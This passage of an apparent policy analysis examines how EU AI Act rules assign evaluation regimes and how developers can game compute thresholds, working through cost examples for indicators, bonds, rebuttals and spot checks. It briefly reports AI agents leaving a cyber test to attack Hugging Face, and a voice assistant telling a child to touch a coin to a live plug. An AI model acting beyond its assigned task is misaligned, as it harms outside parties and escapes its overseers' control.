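Schnitzer and colleagues contrast the AI Act with EU medical-device law, which also sorts products by intended use but has been applied for decades. Devices fall into four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers can assess most class I devices themselves, but an outside body must be involved for the higher classes. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It moves up to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm the patient's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The same image analysis can therefore face different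 scrutiny depending on the decision it supports. Because scrutiny rises in steps with the possible harm, this system is closer to the formula for evaluation length than the AI Act's single line between high-risk and everything else. Sorting by intended use is also easier for medical devices because most of them do one job.

### Systems without a fixed domain

A general-purpose model has no deployment domain until someone puts it to a particular use. Under the draft guidelines, as Gowling WLG summarises them, providers of multi-purpose systems should describe each use so that it can be assessed separately. This is manageable for a product with five functions, but a general chatbot has thousands of uses, and some customers will certainly ask it to rank job applicants or mark exams. If every realistic use counts, nearly every general chatbot becomes high-risk in several areas, and the domain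 no longer distinguishes one chatbot from another. Counting only advertised uses would let a manager rank applicants with a chatbot that nobody has evaluated for hiring.

Companies that build a specific product on someone else's model are easier to assign to a regime. Of 111 generative-AI start-ups in the German study, about 13% were high-risk, and another 59% only had to meet transparency rules, such as telling users they are talking to an AI. But a start-up that builds a hiring tool needs to know how the underlying model behaves, and the model's developer may be the only one with that information. The Omnibus requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information and access the developer will provide, but a start-up will have little bargaining power against one of the largest AI companies.

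Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, can change domain while they work. An office agent might book travel in the morning, then search for job candidates, read their profiles and draft rejections in the afternoon after a manager asks it to fill a vacancy. The law firm Freshfields reports that the draft guidelines treat agents that work together through connected actions as part of the high-risk system they serve. A component stays outside only if it is truly separable, does purely procedural or preparatory work and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. This prevents a company from splitting a hiring system into harmless-looking parts, but it assumes that someone knows in advance what the agents will do together. When OpenAI's agents left a cyber test to attack Hugging Face, a regulator could not have learned anything about the company they broke into from their assigned domain.

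The Omnibus lists agentic AI among the technologies for which outside assessors can seek approval. The list affects who may assess an agent but doesn't determine which domain the agent belongs to.

The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, usually cannot see how it is used. Regulators can still enforce the law against a bank that uses such a model to score borrowers, because the bank is identifiable, already regulated and responsible for what has become a high-risk system. They have no way to do this with an anonymous user who removes the safeguards and runs the model at home, so the last chance to evaluate the model for that kind of use is before its release, when nobody knows the domain. Whoever decides how strictly to test an open-weight model therefore has to consider the most dangerous use it could plausibly support.

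### When the user makes the difference

Two people can use the same system for the same purpose and face different risks. In December 2021 a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug, a danger most adults would have recognised. Williams and Scurrell (2026) cite this case in *The Watchtower Imperative* and argue that developers test their systems as though every user were a typical adult. Their October 2026 proposal would match evaluation to users' stage of life.

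They identify five factors that affect whether a system's behaviour leads to injury: how well users understand what the system is, how easily they can stop using it, whether they are still learning the skills they hand over to it, how much damage their decisions can do, and how likely the system is to replace human contact.

| Age | Factors that raise the risk |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | Poor understanding of the system, skills still forming |
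| 8–12 | Poor understanding, skills still forming, loss of human contact |
| 13–17 | Difficulty stopping, skills still forming, loss of human contact |
| 18–25 | Skills still forming, decisions with serious consequences |
| 26–64 | Decisions with serious consequences |
| 65 and over | Poor understanding, difficulty stopping, decisions with serious consequences, loss of human contact |

The oldest group has the most risk factors, yet almost all existing protections are for children. Evaluators would choose tests to match each factor. For teenagers, they would measure how hard it is to end a conversation and how reliably the system gets help for a user in distress. For older people, they would check how users respond to persuasive messages that claim authority. Outside evaluators would use automated simulations, attacks by experts and monitoring after release.

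The table is Williams and Scurrell's synthesis of other research. They describe the effect on developing skills as a hypothesis, and nobody has shown that evaluations organised this way catch more harm. Age is also a crude risk indicator, since many 70-year-olds are harder to fool than many 30-year-olds. Providers often don't know how old their users are.

The proposal fits products made for one group, such as a talking toy or a companion robot for older people, because the regulator can tell from the product who will use it. A general chatbot has users of every age, so it would need the tests for all six groups. The users' stage of life would then determine what evaluators look for but could not justify a lighter regime. Some harms, such as emotional dependence, take months to develop, so no evaluation before release can observe them, however strict.

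## How developers adapt to the indicators

An indicator such as training compute or intended purpose may track risk well until the law uses it to decide which systems face stricter evaluation. Developers then have a reason to change the indicator. A system may fall below a threshold because it is less risky, or only because its developer wanted the lighter regime.

### When a change pays

A developer gains by changing an indicator if avoiding the extra burden of the strict regime, including any delay, outweighs the losses from the change. Those losses may be money, a weaker product or fewer customers. If the change might be illegal, they also include the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

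Suppose the strict regime starts at 10²⁵ FLOP and costs $5 million more than the light one. If a developer loses $2 million in sales for every 10²⁴ FLOP it gives up, it will cut at most 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to avoid the strict regime. Developers that had planned models of up to 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP will then stop just below the threshold. A developer that had planned a model of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would lose $20 million by stopping there, so it accepts the strict regime. Models therefore cluster just below the threshold, leaving a gap just above it. A market leader planning a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to give up 99% of its compute, which no plausible regulatory burden would justify.

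In this example, the models below the threshold really are smaller, and probably a little less capable. But suppose a developer could remove just over half of a model's compute from the count by changing its accounting method, at a cost of $100,000 in legal fees. The model of 2 × 10²⁵ would escape the strict regime too, without becoming any less dangerous. Changes on paper tend to be cheaper than changes to a system, so developers can use them to bring models under the threshold from much further above it.

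Some changes lower an indicator but may not lower the risk as much. Distillation, for example, sharply cuts the compute count but reduces the model's ability less. A company that stops selling its software for hiring reduces the risk only if its customers stop using it for hiring.

### Setting the threshold in anticipation

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. The paper *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that the number of books in a family's home predicts how well a child does at school. If schools selected pupils by that number, parents could fill an attic with unread books, and the number would no longer be a useful guide.

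In this model, a rule-setter publishes a rule, and the person it applies to can then change their features at a cost. The rule-setter wants to judge the original features. Acceptance is worth 1 to the person and rejection −1, so they make a change only if it costs less than 2. In the book example, the cost of a change is the price of the extra books. For costs of this kind, the best rule is a single threshold, which the rule-setter shifts to allow for how much people will change their features.

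A regulator could also lower a compute threshold to offset underreporting. Suppose it wants strict evaluation for every model above 10²⁵ FLOP and knows that any developer can easily reduce its reported figure by 20%. If the threshold is 10²⁵, a model of 1.2 × 10²⁵ avoids strict evaluation by reporting 9.6 × 10²⁴. Lowering the threshold to 8 × 10²⁴ brings that model under strict evaluation, while a model of 9 × 10²⁴ can still get the light regime by reporting 7.2 × 10²⁴.

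Every model then ends up under the right regime, but only because developers of models between 8 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ go through an accounting exercise that makes nobody safer. A developer in that range that reports its compute straightforwardly gets a false alarm. The adjustment is also unnecessary if developers respond by training smaller models, because the reported figure is then accurate.

The regulator needs to know how much money or effort developers would need to change an indicator. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when they had misjudged the effort that changes required and only a little gaming took place. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), the rule-setter starts without knowing how hard changes are and improves its rule each round by watching how people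 respond. An AI regulator may see only a few dozen models a year, which would give it much less to learn from than the thousands of messages available to a spam filter.

### What companies did at other thresholds

Financial regulation provides a well-studied example. Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a company's managers and its outside auditor to test and report on its controls over financial reporting. *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016) explains that much of the compliance cost is fixed, so the burden is especially heavy for small companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) therefore repeatedly postponed the requirement for companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outsiders) below $75 million. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted these companies from the auditor requirement.

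RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reports that, among companies with a stock market value of up to $75 million, median audit fees in 2004 were 1.14% of revenue for those that filed the reports and 0.79% for those that did not. At those rates, a company with revenue of $50 million would save roughly $175,000 a year by not filing, not counting its own staff's time.

*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) studied how companies responded between 2003 and 2008. It found that some kept their float below $75 million by investing less, paying more cash to shareholders, reducing the number of shares held by outsiders and disclosing more bad news. Investing less makes a company smaller, but moving shares from outsiders to insiders lowers the float without making the company's accounts any more reliable.

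The economist Peter Iliev compared companies on either side of the threshold in a 2010 article in the *Journal of Finance*. Compliance made their reported earnings more conservative, but on balance it reduced the market value of small companies. That gave companies near the threshold a good reason to avoid crossing it.

Even so, the clustering was modest. Companies bunched below $75 million mainly between 2003 and 2009, and hardly at all between 2010 and 2015.

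In France, many labour laws start to apply when a company has 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates what these laws cost by combining data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 with an economic model of how large each firm would be without the laws. It estimates that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. The estimated loss to the economy is 3.4% of GDP because French wages adjust only partly, and it would be 1.3% if they adjusted fully. An earlier version of the paper found that workers lose most, while small firms gain.

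Clustering at a threshold is good evidence that the threshold changes behaviour, provided nothing else happens at the same point. It does not by itself show how large the burden is, because a small cluster could mean that the burden is light or that avoidance is expensive. The bunching at $75 million may have faded because compliance became cheaper, because avoidance became harder, or for some other reason. Clustering also does not show whether companies shrank or only changed their figures. Neither case shows how much harm the exempt companies caused, which an AI regulator would most want to know.

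### Looking for a cluster in AI

There seems to be no published evidence that AI models cluster just below 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10²⁶, so few developers have disclosed their compute that outsiders would struggle to see a cluster. Compute figures are uncertain even at much lower levels. Epoch AI has identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that may be above it, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

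The EU's own rules could make it hard to tell whether a cluster of models reported just below the compute threshold reflects avoidance or uncertainty. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept an estimate of training compute if the provider believes it is accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore report 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith for a model that really used 1.2 × 10²⁵.

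A better test would compare developers' plans with what they did. The guidelines expect providers to estimate a model's compute before the main training run. If many developers cut a model's planned compute from slightly above the threshold to slightly below it, avoidance would be a likely explanation. But a provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute without having to notify the Commission, so companies may never disclose the most useful figures.

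### What counts as training compute

The definition of training compute gives developers choices, because training a model involves more than one run. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting nearly all the compute a developer uses to produce the final system. The Commission's guidelines also count, in principle, any compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but they allow several exceptions.

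| What the compute was for | Commission's guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training the larger model used in distillation | Leave out | Count |
| Generating synthetic training data | Count, including discarded samples, unless the data is public | Count, unless the data was already free and open |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | Leave out | Count |
| Training a model to refuse criminal requests | Count | Leave out if it does not also improve capabilities |

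The first row makes the biggest difference. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then uses its answers to train a smaller one. Generating the answers takes 10²⁴ FLOP and training on them takes 8 × 10²⁴. Under the guidelines, the smaller model's total is 9 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. Including the larger model's training compute would raise the total to 3.9 × 10²⁵. According to Casper and colleagues, the Commission's draft counted such models, so the final guidelines introduced this gap.

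Developers could also use the exception for public data to report less compute without using less. A developer could publish its synthetic data before training on it and then leave out the compute that produced it. This would give competitors the data for free, so it would be worthwhile only if it spared the developer a large burden. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released within, say, six months before the project began.

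The last row shows how an indicator can discourage safety work. The guidelines count all compute that directly updates a model's parameters, including compute used to train it to refuse dangerous requests. A developer very close to the threshold could get below it by doing less of this training. Exempting safety training would remove that incentive, but developers could then label ordinary training as safety training. Casper and colleagues would require a justification that an auditor can check.

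Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, also warns in *The Limits of Thresholds* that developers may try to game compute thresholds instead of dealing with risks. It asks for clearer definitions of how to count FLOP. Cohere has an interest in lighter rules, but the disagreements in the table support its point.

### Dividing the work and narrowing the purpose

CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that the AI Act assumes a mostly linear chain from model to system to user, but in practice models build on each other's outputs and companies combine several models in one product. A developer could therefore divide a project among companies so that none reaches a threshold. For example, one company could train a model halfway and another could finish it.

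The Commission's guidelines cover the simplest cases. If one company develops a model on behalf of another, which then puts it on the market, the second company is the provider. If several organisations develop a model for a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator. Casper and colleagues would treat legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer. But companies can cooperate without a formal agreement, and some projects that build on each other's open models have no other connection.

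Revenue can be divided too. California's SB 53 prevents this by adding together the revenues of a developer and its affiliates.

Declaring a narrow purpose helps a developer less with general-purpose models than with the high-risk systems in the last section. In the guidelines' example, a model trained only to transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model, even if its training used 10²⁴ FLOP. Classification depends on what the model can do competently, so a developer cannot exempt a general chatbot by calling it a transcription tool.

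Declaring where a model may be sold can have a larger effect. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the EU market, and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, that company becomes the model's provider. The developer gives up European customers but avoids the provider's duties, which fall on a company that knows much less about how the model was made. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies can still avoid the Act by relocating themselves or their models, even though EU lawmakers meant to hold European and foreign providers to the same standard.

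### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many companies fine-tune a model that someone else trained. The guidelines treat such a company as the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, a change counts as significant when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a third of that is about 1.3 × 10²⁵. A modifier that does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it has to use a lower threshold. If the original model poses systemic risk, that threshold is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore make the rule almost four times as strict for its customers.

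A new provider must document only the modification. If the original model was classified as posing systemic risk, the new provider must also notify the Commission and carry out its own risk assessment. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the AI Office assumed no existing modification was large enough to trigger these additional duties.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more compute when the model is larger. The threshold is a reasonable measure of how much new training took place but a poor measure of how much the risk has changed. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on 100 million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/50,000 of the threshold. A modifier could weaken a model's safeguards with that much training and still fall far below the threshold. The wording about systemic risk might cover such a case, but the European Commission's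 *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and mentions only the one-third rule of thumb.

The rule also leaves a gap just above 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose one company trains an open model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and an unconnected company modifies it using another 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.15 × 10²⁵, but by the rule of thumb neither company has the duties that come with systemic risk, because the original model was below the threshold and the modification used less than a third of the original model's compute. If the second company had worked on behalf of the first, all of the compute would have counted towards the first company's model. With a single modification, the gap extends only to about 1.33 × 10²⁵, but the guidelines' rules on modifiers do not cover a series of changes by different companies.

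California's SB 1047 would have set a second threshold for modifications to models it already covered. Casper and colleagues mention this option because a modest amount of extra training can greatly change a capable model. A lower threshold would cover more of the dangerous modifications, but also many made by start-ups for simple purposes, such as a chatbot that answers questions about insurance.

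### Making avoidance harder

A regulator can use several indicators at once. Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for compute and cost, because a developer can often trade one for the other. For example, a developer can pay people to write training data, which costs a lot of money but uses no compute, or generate the data by machine, which costs little but uses a lot of compute.

How the regulator combines the indicators affects whether developers find it worthwhile to avoid the strict regime. Suppose the strict regime would cost a developer an extra $5 million, and the developer could get below the compute threshold for $3 million or below the cost threshold for $4 million. If the regime applies only to models above both thresholds, the developer spends $3 million to avoid it. If it applies to models above either threshold, avoiding it would cost up to $7 million, so the developer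 stays in the regime. The drawback of the second rule is that a larger number of safe systems fall under the strict regime, and every developer has to keep two sets of figures.

Gradual duties remove much of the reason to stop just below a threshold. In the first example, the burden jumped by $5 million at 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose it instead rises by $1 million for every 10²⁴ FLOP above that point, up to the same $5 million. A developer that gives up 10²⁴ FLOP still loses $2 million in sales but now saves only $1 million, so it has no reason to cut. However, models just above the threshold then get much less scrutiny. A regulator can vary the length of a test or its token budget, but some duties, such as an independent audit, cannot be divided. Tiers are a compromise, with a smaller jump in burden at each step and possibly fewer models clustered just below it.

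Updating the thresholds keeps them useful as technology changes, but it makes it harder for developers to plan. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to revise the 10²⁵ threshold and that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

Casper and colleagues suggest updates every three or six months. A developer might then start a training run under one rule and finish it under another. The regulator could apply the threshold in force when training began, but developers would hurry to start before a stricter one took effect.

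EU law already has a partial substitute for updating the compute threshold. A provider whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that it does not match the most advanced models, a standard the Commission treats as rising over time. The developer of an ordinary model can therefore lawfully seek to avoid the stricter rules without changing its training compute. The provider must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot succeed by showing that its safeguards make a capable model safe.

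Requiring records from developers below the threshold makes avoidance easier to detect. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes the computing resources used, and the AI Office can ask to see it. The Commission generally considers a model general-purpose above 10²³ FLOP, while the systemic-risk threshold is 10²⁵. It could therefore check a total just under that threshold, such as 9.5 × 10²⁴, if it looked suspicious. Providers of free and open-source models below 10²⁵ are usually exempt, so the requirement doesn't cover many of the models that other companies build on.

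Casper and colleagues would go further and require an itemised report, with a calculation for each activity and a reason for each exemption. They acknowledge that this would add to the burden and could expose sensitive information if the report leaked.

Finally, a regulator can judge an arrangement by its substance rather than its form. For example, the Commission can designate models below the 10²⁵ threshold, however their developers counted the compute. A provider that crosses the threshold without notifying the Commission can face a fine, and its duties apply from the moment the model crossed it.

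Such powers make avoidance less rewarding, but they also make it harder for honest developers to know which rules apply to them. Two start-ups that share an open model cannot be certain when their cooperation makes them one developer. A company whose model the Commission designates must wait six months before asking for a reassessment. The guidelines offer some predictability, but they do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can definitively interpret the Act. Precise rules would remove much of this uncertainty, but developers would then know exactly how far they could go before stricter rules applied.

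## Comparing and combining the rules

A regulator may do better assigning tests by a risk indicator, even one that some developers evade, than offering a menu that developers misjudge or giving every developer the same test. How the rules rank depends on what tests cost, how much they miss and how much developers know, so the fairest way to compare the rules is to apply them all to the same hypothetical industry.

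### One hundred models

The industry produces 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. Each dangerous model that reaches the market costs society $50 million. A light test costs $0.1 million and misses 60% of dangerous models, while a full test costs $2 million and misses 10%. Safe models always pass. Each released model earns its developer $30 million.

The indicator flags 8 of the dangerous models and 12 of the safe ones, and flagged models take the full test. Under the menu, a developer chooses between the full test and the light test with a bond of 60. Posting the bond costs 2% of its value, or 1.2. If a dangerous model reaches the market, the regulator finds out half the time, and the developer then forfeits the bond.

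| Rule | Tests | Fees | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light test for all | 10 | 0 | 300 | 310 |
| Full test for all | 200 | 0 | 50 | 250 |
| Regulator knows each type | 29 | 0 | 50 | 79 |
| Indicator | 48 | 0 | 100 | 148 |
| Indicator, but four of the eight flagged dangerous models slip under the line | 40 | 0 | 200 | 240 |
| Menu, developers know their type | 29 | 108 | 50 | 187 |
| Menu, every developer believes its risk is 10% | 10 | 120 | 300 | 430 |
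| Menu for flagged models only, developers know their type | 25 | 14 | 100 | 140 |

The 79 is a benchmark for a regulator that uses what it knows only to choose the test. A regulator that was certain a model was dangerous would ban it.

### What drives the ranking

A full test costs 1.9 more than a light one. For a dangerous model, it lowers the chance of a false pass by 50 percentage points, which saves 25 on average. The full test is worth its extra cost when the chance that a model is dangerous is above 7.6%. The average chance in this industry is 10%, so the full test is the better single standard. If only five models in 100 were dangerous, the light test would be better, with a total cost of 160 compared with 225 for the full test.

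The indicator does well because it sorts models into two groups, one with a share of dangerous models above that 7.6% and one with a share below it. Of the flagged models, 40% are dangerous, compared with 2.5% of the rest. Each dangerous model that moves below the indicator's threshold adds about 23 to the total. The indicator is still slightly better than giving every model the full test if four do so, but worse if five do, when the total reaches 264.

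If developers know whether their models are dangerous, the menu leads those with dangerous models to choose the full test and those with safe models to choose the light one. A developer with a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing the full test, so it expects to earn 3 and pay 2, a gain of 1. With the light test, it expects to earn 18, lose 18 of its bond, and pay 1.3 for the test and the fee, a net loss of 1.3. A developer with a safe model expects to gain 28 from the full test and 28.7 from the light one.

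These margins are small. If the regulator discovered only 40% of dangerous releases instead of half, the developer of a dangerous model would expect 2.3 from the light test and switch to it.

Whether this menu costs less than the indicator depends on how much of the fee is a real cost to society. If a bank charges 2% because its capital has to sit idle, the whole fee is a real cost, and the menu costs 187. If the fee is only a transfer, the menu costs 79. The menu costs less than the indicator as long as less than about 64% of the fee is a real cost. Bonds for 90 safe models would tie up $5.4 billion, so a large part of the fee is probably a real cost.

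At fees above about 3.2%, safe developers also prefer the full test, and the total becomes 250. A small company paying 5% for its bond would choose the full test however safe its model was, so the menu would partly sort developers by their access to credit.

A bigger weakness is that developers may not know whether their systems are dangerous. At these prices, a developer chooses the light test if it puts the chance of danger below about 23%, but a full test is better for society whenever that chance is above 7.6%. If every developer puts the chance at the average of 10%, they all choose the light test and also pay for bonds, which is why the total reaches 430. Excluding fees, the total is still 310, the same as under the light test for all.

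The regulator can fix much of this with a larger bond. A bond of 71 lowers the switching point to 7.6%. Developers that know only the average then take the full test, and the total falls from 430 to 250. Developers that know their type still separate, but the higher fees raise the total from 187 to 207. A regulator that doubts how much developers know should accept that increase. It can't raise the bond above 95, because safe developers would then leave the light test.

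The regulator could also add a charge of just over 1 to the price of the full test. A developer that knew its model was dangerous would then lose money on either option and stay out of the market. The total would fall to 117 with fees, or 9 without. But this deters only developers that are almost certain their model is dangerous, and one that put the probability at 90% would still take the full test.

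Offering the menu only to flagged models saves just 8 or so compared with using the indicator alone. Each of the 12 safe models in that group saves 1.9 on testing and pays 1.2 for a bond. The combination also works better when developers don't know whether their own models are dangerous. If they know only that 40% of flagged models are dangerous, they will take the full test, and the total returns to 148. If they ignore the flag and still assume a 10% chance of danger, they take the light test, and the total rises to 334. The regulator would therefore have a good reason to publish how accurate its flags have been.

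This combination does little about avoidance. If four dangerous models slip under the line, it costs 232, almost as much as the indicator alone.

### Letting developers contest the flag

EU law already uses a risk indicator but lets providers contest the result. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. When notifying the Commission, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

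The timing makes a rebuttal difficult. Developers plan their compute in advance, according to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, so the duty to notify may arise before anyone can test the model. The provider would then have to base its rebuttal on a forecast of the model's capabilities.

Rebuttals can save money in the 100-model example, but only if the regulator rarely misjudges them. Suppose each rebuttal costs 0.5 to prepare and assess. All 20 flagged developers will submit one, because a successful rebuttal is worth about 17 to the developer of a dangerous model. If the regulator accepts the rebuttals for the 12 safe models and rejects those for the eight dangerous ones, the total cost falls from 148 to 135. One mistaken acceptance raises it to 158. On average, rebuttals reduce the total cost only if the regulator wrongly accepts fewer than about 7% of the dangerous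 models. The rebuttal process would therefore need a lower error rate than the full test, at a quarter of the cost.

That is a good argument for the law's strict wording. It is also a reason to think that rebuttals are a poor remedy for a threshold that has become too low. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code of practice's safety chapter assumed that only about five to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the Commission for a "rapid and reliable" way to contest the presumption and suggested updating the threshold. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, so a long queue of rebuttals could leave ordinary models under the strict regime for much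 of their commercial life.

The Commission can also correct errors in the other direction by designating a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. In the example, moving one unflagged dangerous model to the full test saves about 23, enough to offset 12 unnecessary full tests of safe models. Finding a missed dangerous model is therefore worth far more than removing an undeserved flag. Yet *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February, based on an internal document, that the Commission had put off work on the rules for designation.

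### Models similar to ones already assessed

The code of practice requires less testing of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates this with Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, three models of decreasing size. If Anthropic shows that Opus is safe and protects Sonnet and Haiku in similar ways, it has little left to do for them.

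The developer has to make the comparison separately for each systemic risk. A model might qualify with respect to cyberattacks but still need a full evaluation for biological weapons. Besides comparing test scores, the developer must look for ways the new model could cause harm that the reference model could not. The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement error and explain its reasoning in its report to the AI Office.

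If a model qualifies for a risk, its developer can skip outside evaluation of that risk and need not give independent researchers free access to the model after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, its developer can also skip the report that the code otherwise requires every six months for the developer's most capable models.

Whether the exemption is worthwhile depends on how similar the risks of related models are. Suppose a developer in the example releases one large model and two smaller ones. Giving the smaller ones the light test saves 3.8. By the earlier arithmetic, this is worthwhile only if each of them has less than a 7.6% chance of being dangerous once the large model has passed. A smaller model is usually less capable, but it could be more dangerous if its safeguards are easier to defeat. The code therefore covers safeguards as well as capabilities.

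The reference model must normally have completed the full assessment, but a model that was on the market before the code came out in July 2025 can also qualify if there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Such a model may never have had an evaluation that would meet the code's standards. This exception does limited harm because new models must score about as low as the old one, and today's most capable models will not.

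A developer could also try to use each exempted model as the reference for the next. If each model scored 3% higher than its predecessor, the tenth would score about 34% higher than the original. The code's wording seems to prevent this, because an exempted model has not completed the full assessment.

The code sets no expiry date for a reference model. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the frontier, also accepts comparisons with models that evaluators have already tested. But once a developer reaches the full-evaluation stage, the template requires a new evaluation at least every six months, and for any model with four times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) of the last model evaluated. A time limit is useful because new tools and prompts can make an old model more capable. The code instead relies on developers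 to notice such changes and update their reports.

### A minimum for all, with rewards for more

A regulator could require a light test of every model and offer rewards, such as faster approval or access to government contracts, to developers that volunteer for a full one. These rewards can attract the wrong developers, although they seem like an inexpensive way to get more testing.

Suppose that in the example a developer earns an extra 5 if its model passes the full test. Developers of safe models choose the full test, because they always pass and the extra testing costs them only 1.9. The developer of a dangerous model expects 1.5 from the full test and 17.9 from the light one, so it chooses the light one. The industry then spends 180 on full tests, all of them on safe models. Even if the reward costs society nothing, the total is 481, the worst result so far.

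The regulator would at least learn which developers declined, and it could fully test their models. But once developers expected that, they would all volunteer, and the total would be 250.

Europe offers a weak reward of this kind. The AI Act's duties apply to everyone, but EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* reports that the AI Office planned to work closely with providers in the first year, particularly those that followed the code. Developers of safe and dangerous models both benefit from help with compliance, so accepting it reveals little about risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced that the office has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026. Signing the code could now reveal more if the office investigates non-signatories more closely and those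 investigations find what developers would rather hide.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes three tiers that determine who may use a system. Within a tier, a system gets the widest access if it has passed the relevant danger tests and its safeguards survive attempts to remove them. Without this evidence, it gets the narrowest access or moves to the next tier up until its developer supplies it. A developer with something to hide therefore can't keep wide access by declining the tests. The proposal concerns access rather than the strictness of tests, but a regulator could apply the same principle to evaluation regimes.

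Rewards may be more useful for encouraging effort than for sorting developers. A developer that improves a dangerous model until it can pass the full test has prevented harm. The example leaves out this benefit because it treats each model's risk as fixed.

### Self-reports and spot checks

A regulator can ask developers how risky their models are, assign regimes according to the answers, and check some of the answers at random. Developers tell the truth if the chance of being caught in a lie, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the benefit of understating the risk.

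Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 why self-reporting can save money in law enforcement. Suppose a polluter has a 20% chance of getting caught and the fine is $1 million. If the regulator offers a fine of just under $200,000 to polluters that report themselves, they will accept. Polluting still costs them almost the same on average, so the deterrent is about as strong, but the regulator no longer has to investigate the companies that came forward. For AI models, the full test would play the role of the smaller fine.

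In the 100-model example, a developer that reports a dangerous model takes the full test and expects to gain 1. If it lies and takes the light test, it expects to gain 17.9, which is 16.9 more. The regulator spot-checks models with the full test before release and fines a developer 60 if it finds a lie. A developer that is caught also loses the release, worth 18 on average, so it loses 78 in all. Since a check misses 10% of dangerous models, developers tell the truth if the regulator checks more than about 24% of the models reported as safe.

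| Penalty for a lie | Share of "safe" reports to check | Cost of checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 24% | 43 | 122 |
| 200 | 9% | 16 | 95 |

Both totals are lower than the cost of the indicator, and the regulator needs no information about the models except what developers report. Higher penalties reduce the number of checks needed, but a developer that can't pay 200 won't fear losing it. Waiting until after release to check models also weakens the threat, because a caught developer has already earned its money. The regulator would then have to check 31% of the models at the lower penalty, and the public would already have suffered some of the harm.

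Spot checks can also find dangers that developers don't know about. If every developer believes its model has the average risk of 10%, they all report their models as safe. The light test with a 24% spot-check rate then gives a total of about 293, which is worse than a full test for all but much better than the menu's 430, because the menu includes no check on developers that choose the light test. The regulator should not fine honest mistakes as if they were lies, but it may struggle to tell them apart without seeing a developer's internal results.

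The code's exemption for similar models is a form of self-report, since the developer itself claims that the new model is no riskier than the old one. For a provider of general-purpose models with a turnover of €1 billion, the AI Act's maximum fine is €30 million. If a false claim saved the provider €6 million in testing and delay, the AI Office would have to catch at least one in five to make such claims unprofitable, even if it always imposed the maximum fine. A false claim could save a market leader much more, but the fine could also be much larger.

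### Where to aim the checks

Checking every report at the same rate wastes effort, because people gain more from some lies than from others. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) shows how to divide the checks. One example is a US benefit that limits most applicants to $2,000 in assets. The agency can't verify every claim, so it must decide which ones to audit.

In their model, a person who falsely reports type k expects to gain

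pay(k) − p(k)·pen(k)

where pay(k) is what the report is worth, p(k) is the chance of an audit and pen(k) is the penalty. If the regulator wants every lie to be worth no more than some amount u, it has to audit report k with probability

p(k) = (pay(k) − u) / pen(k)

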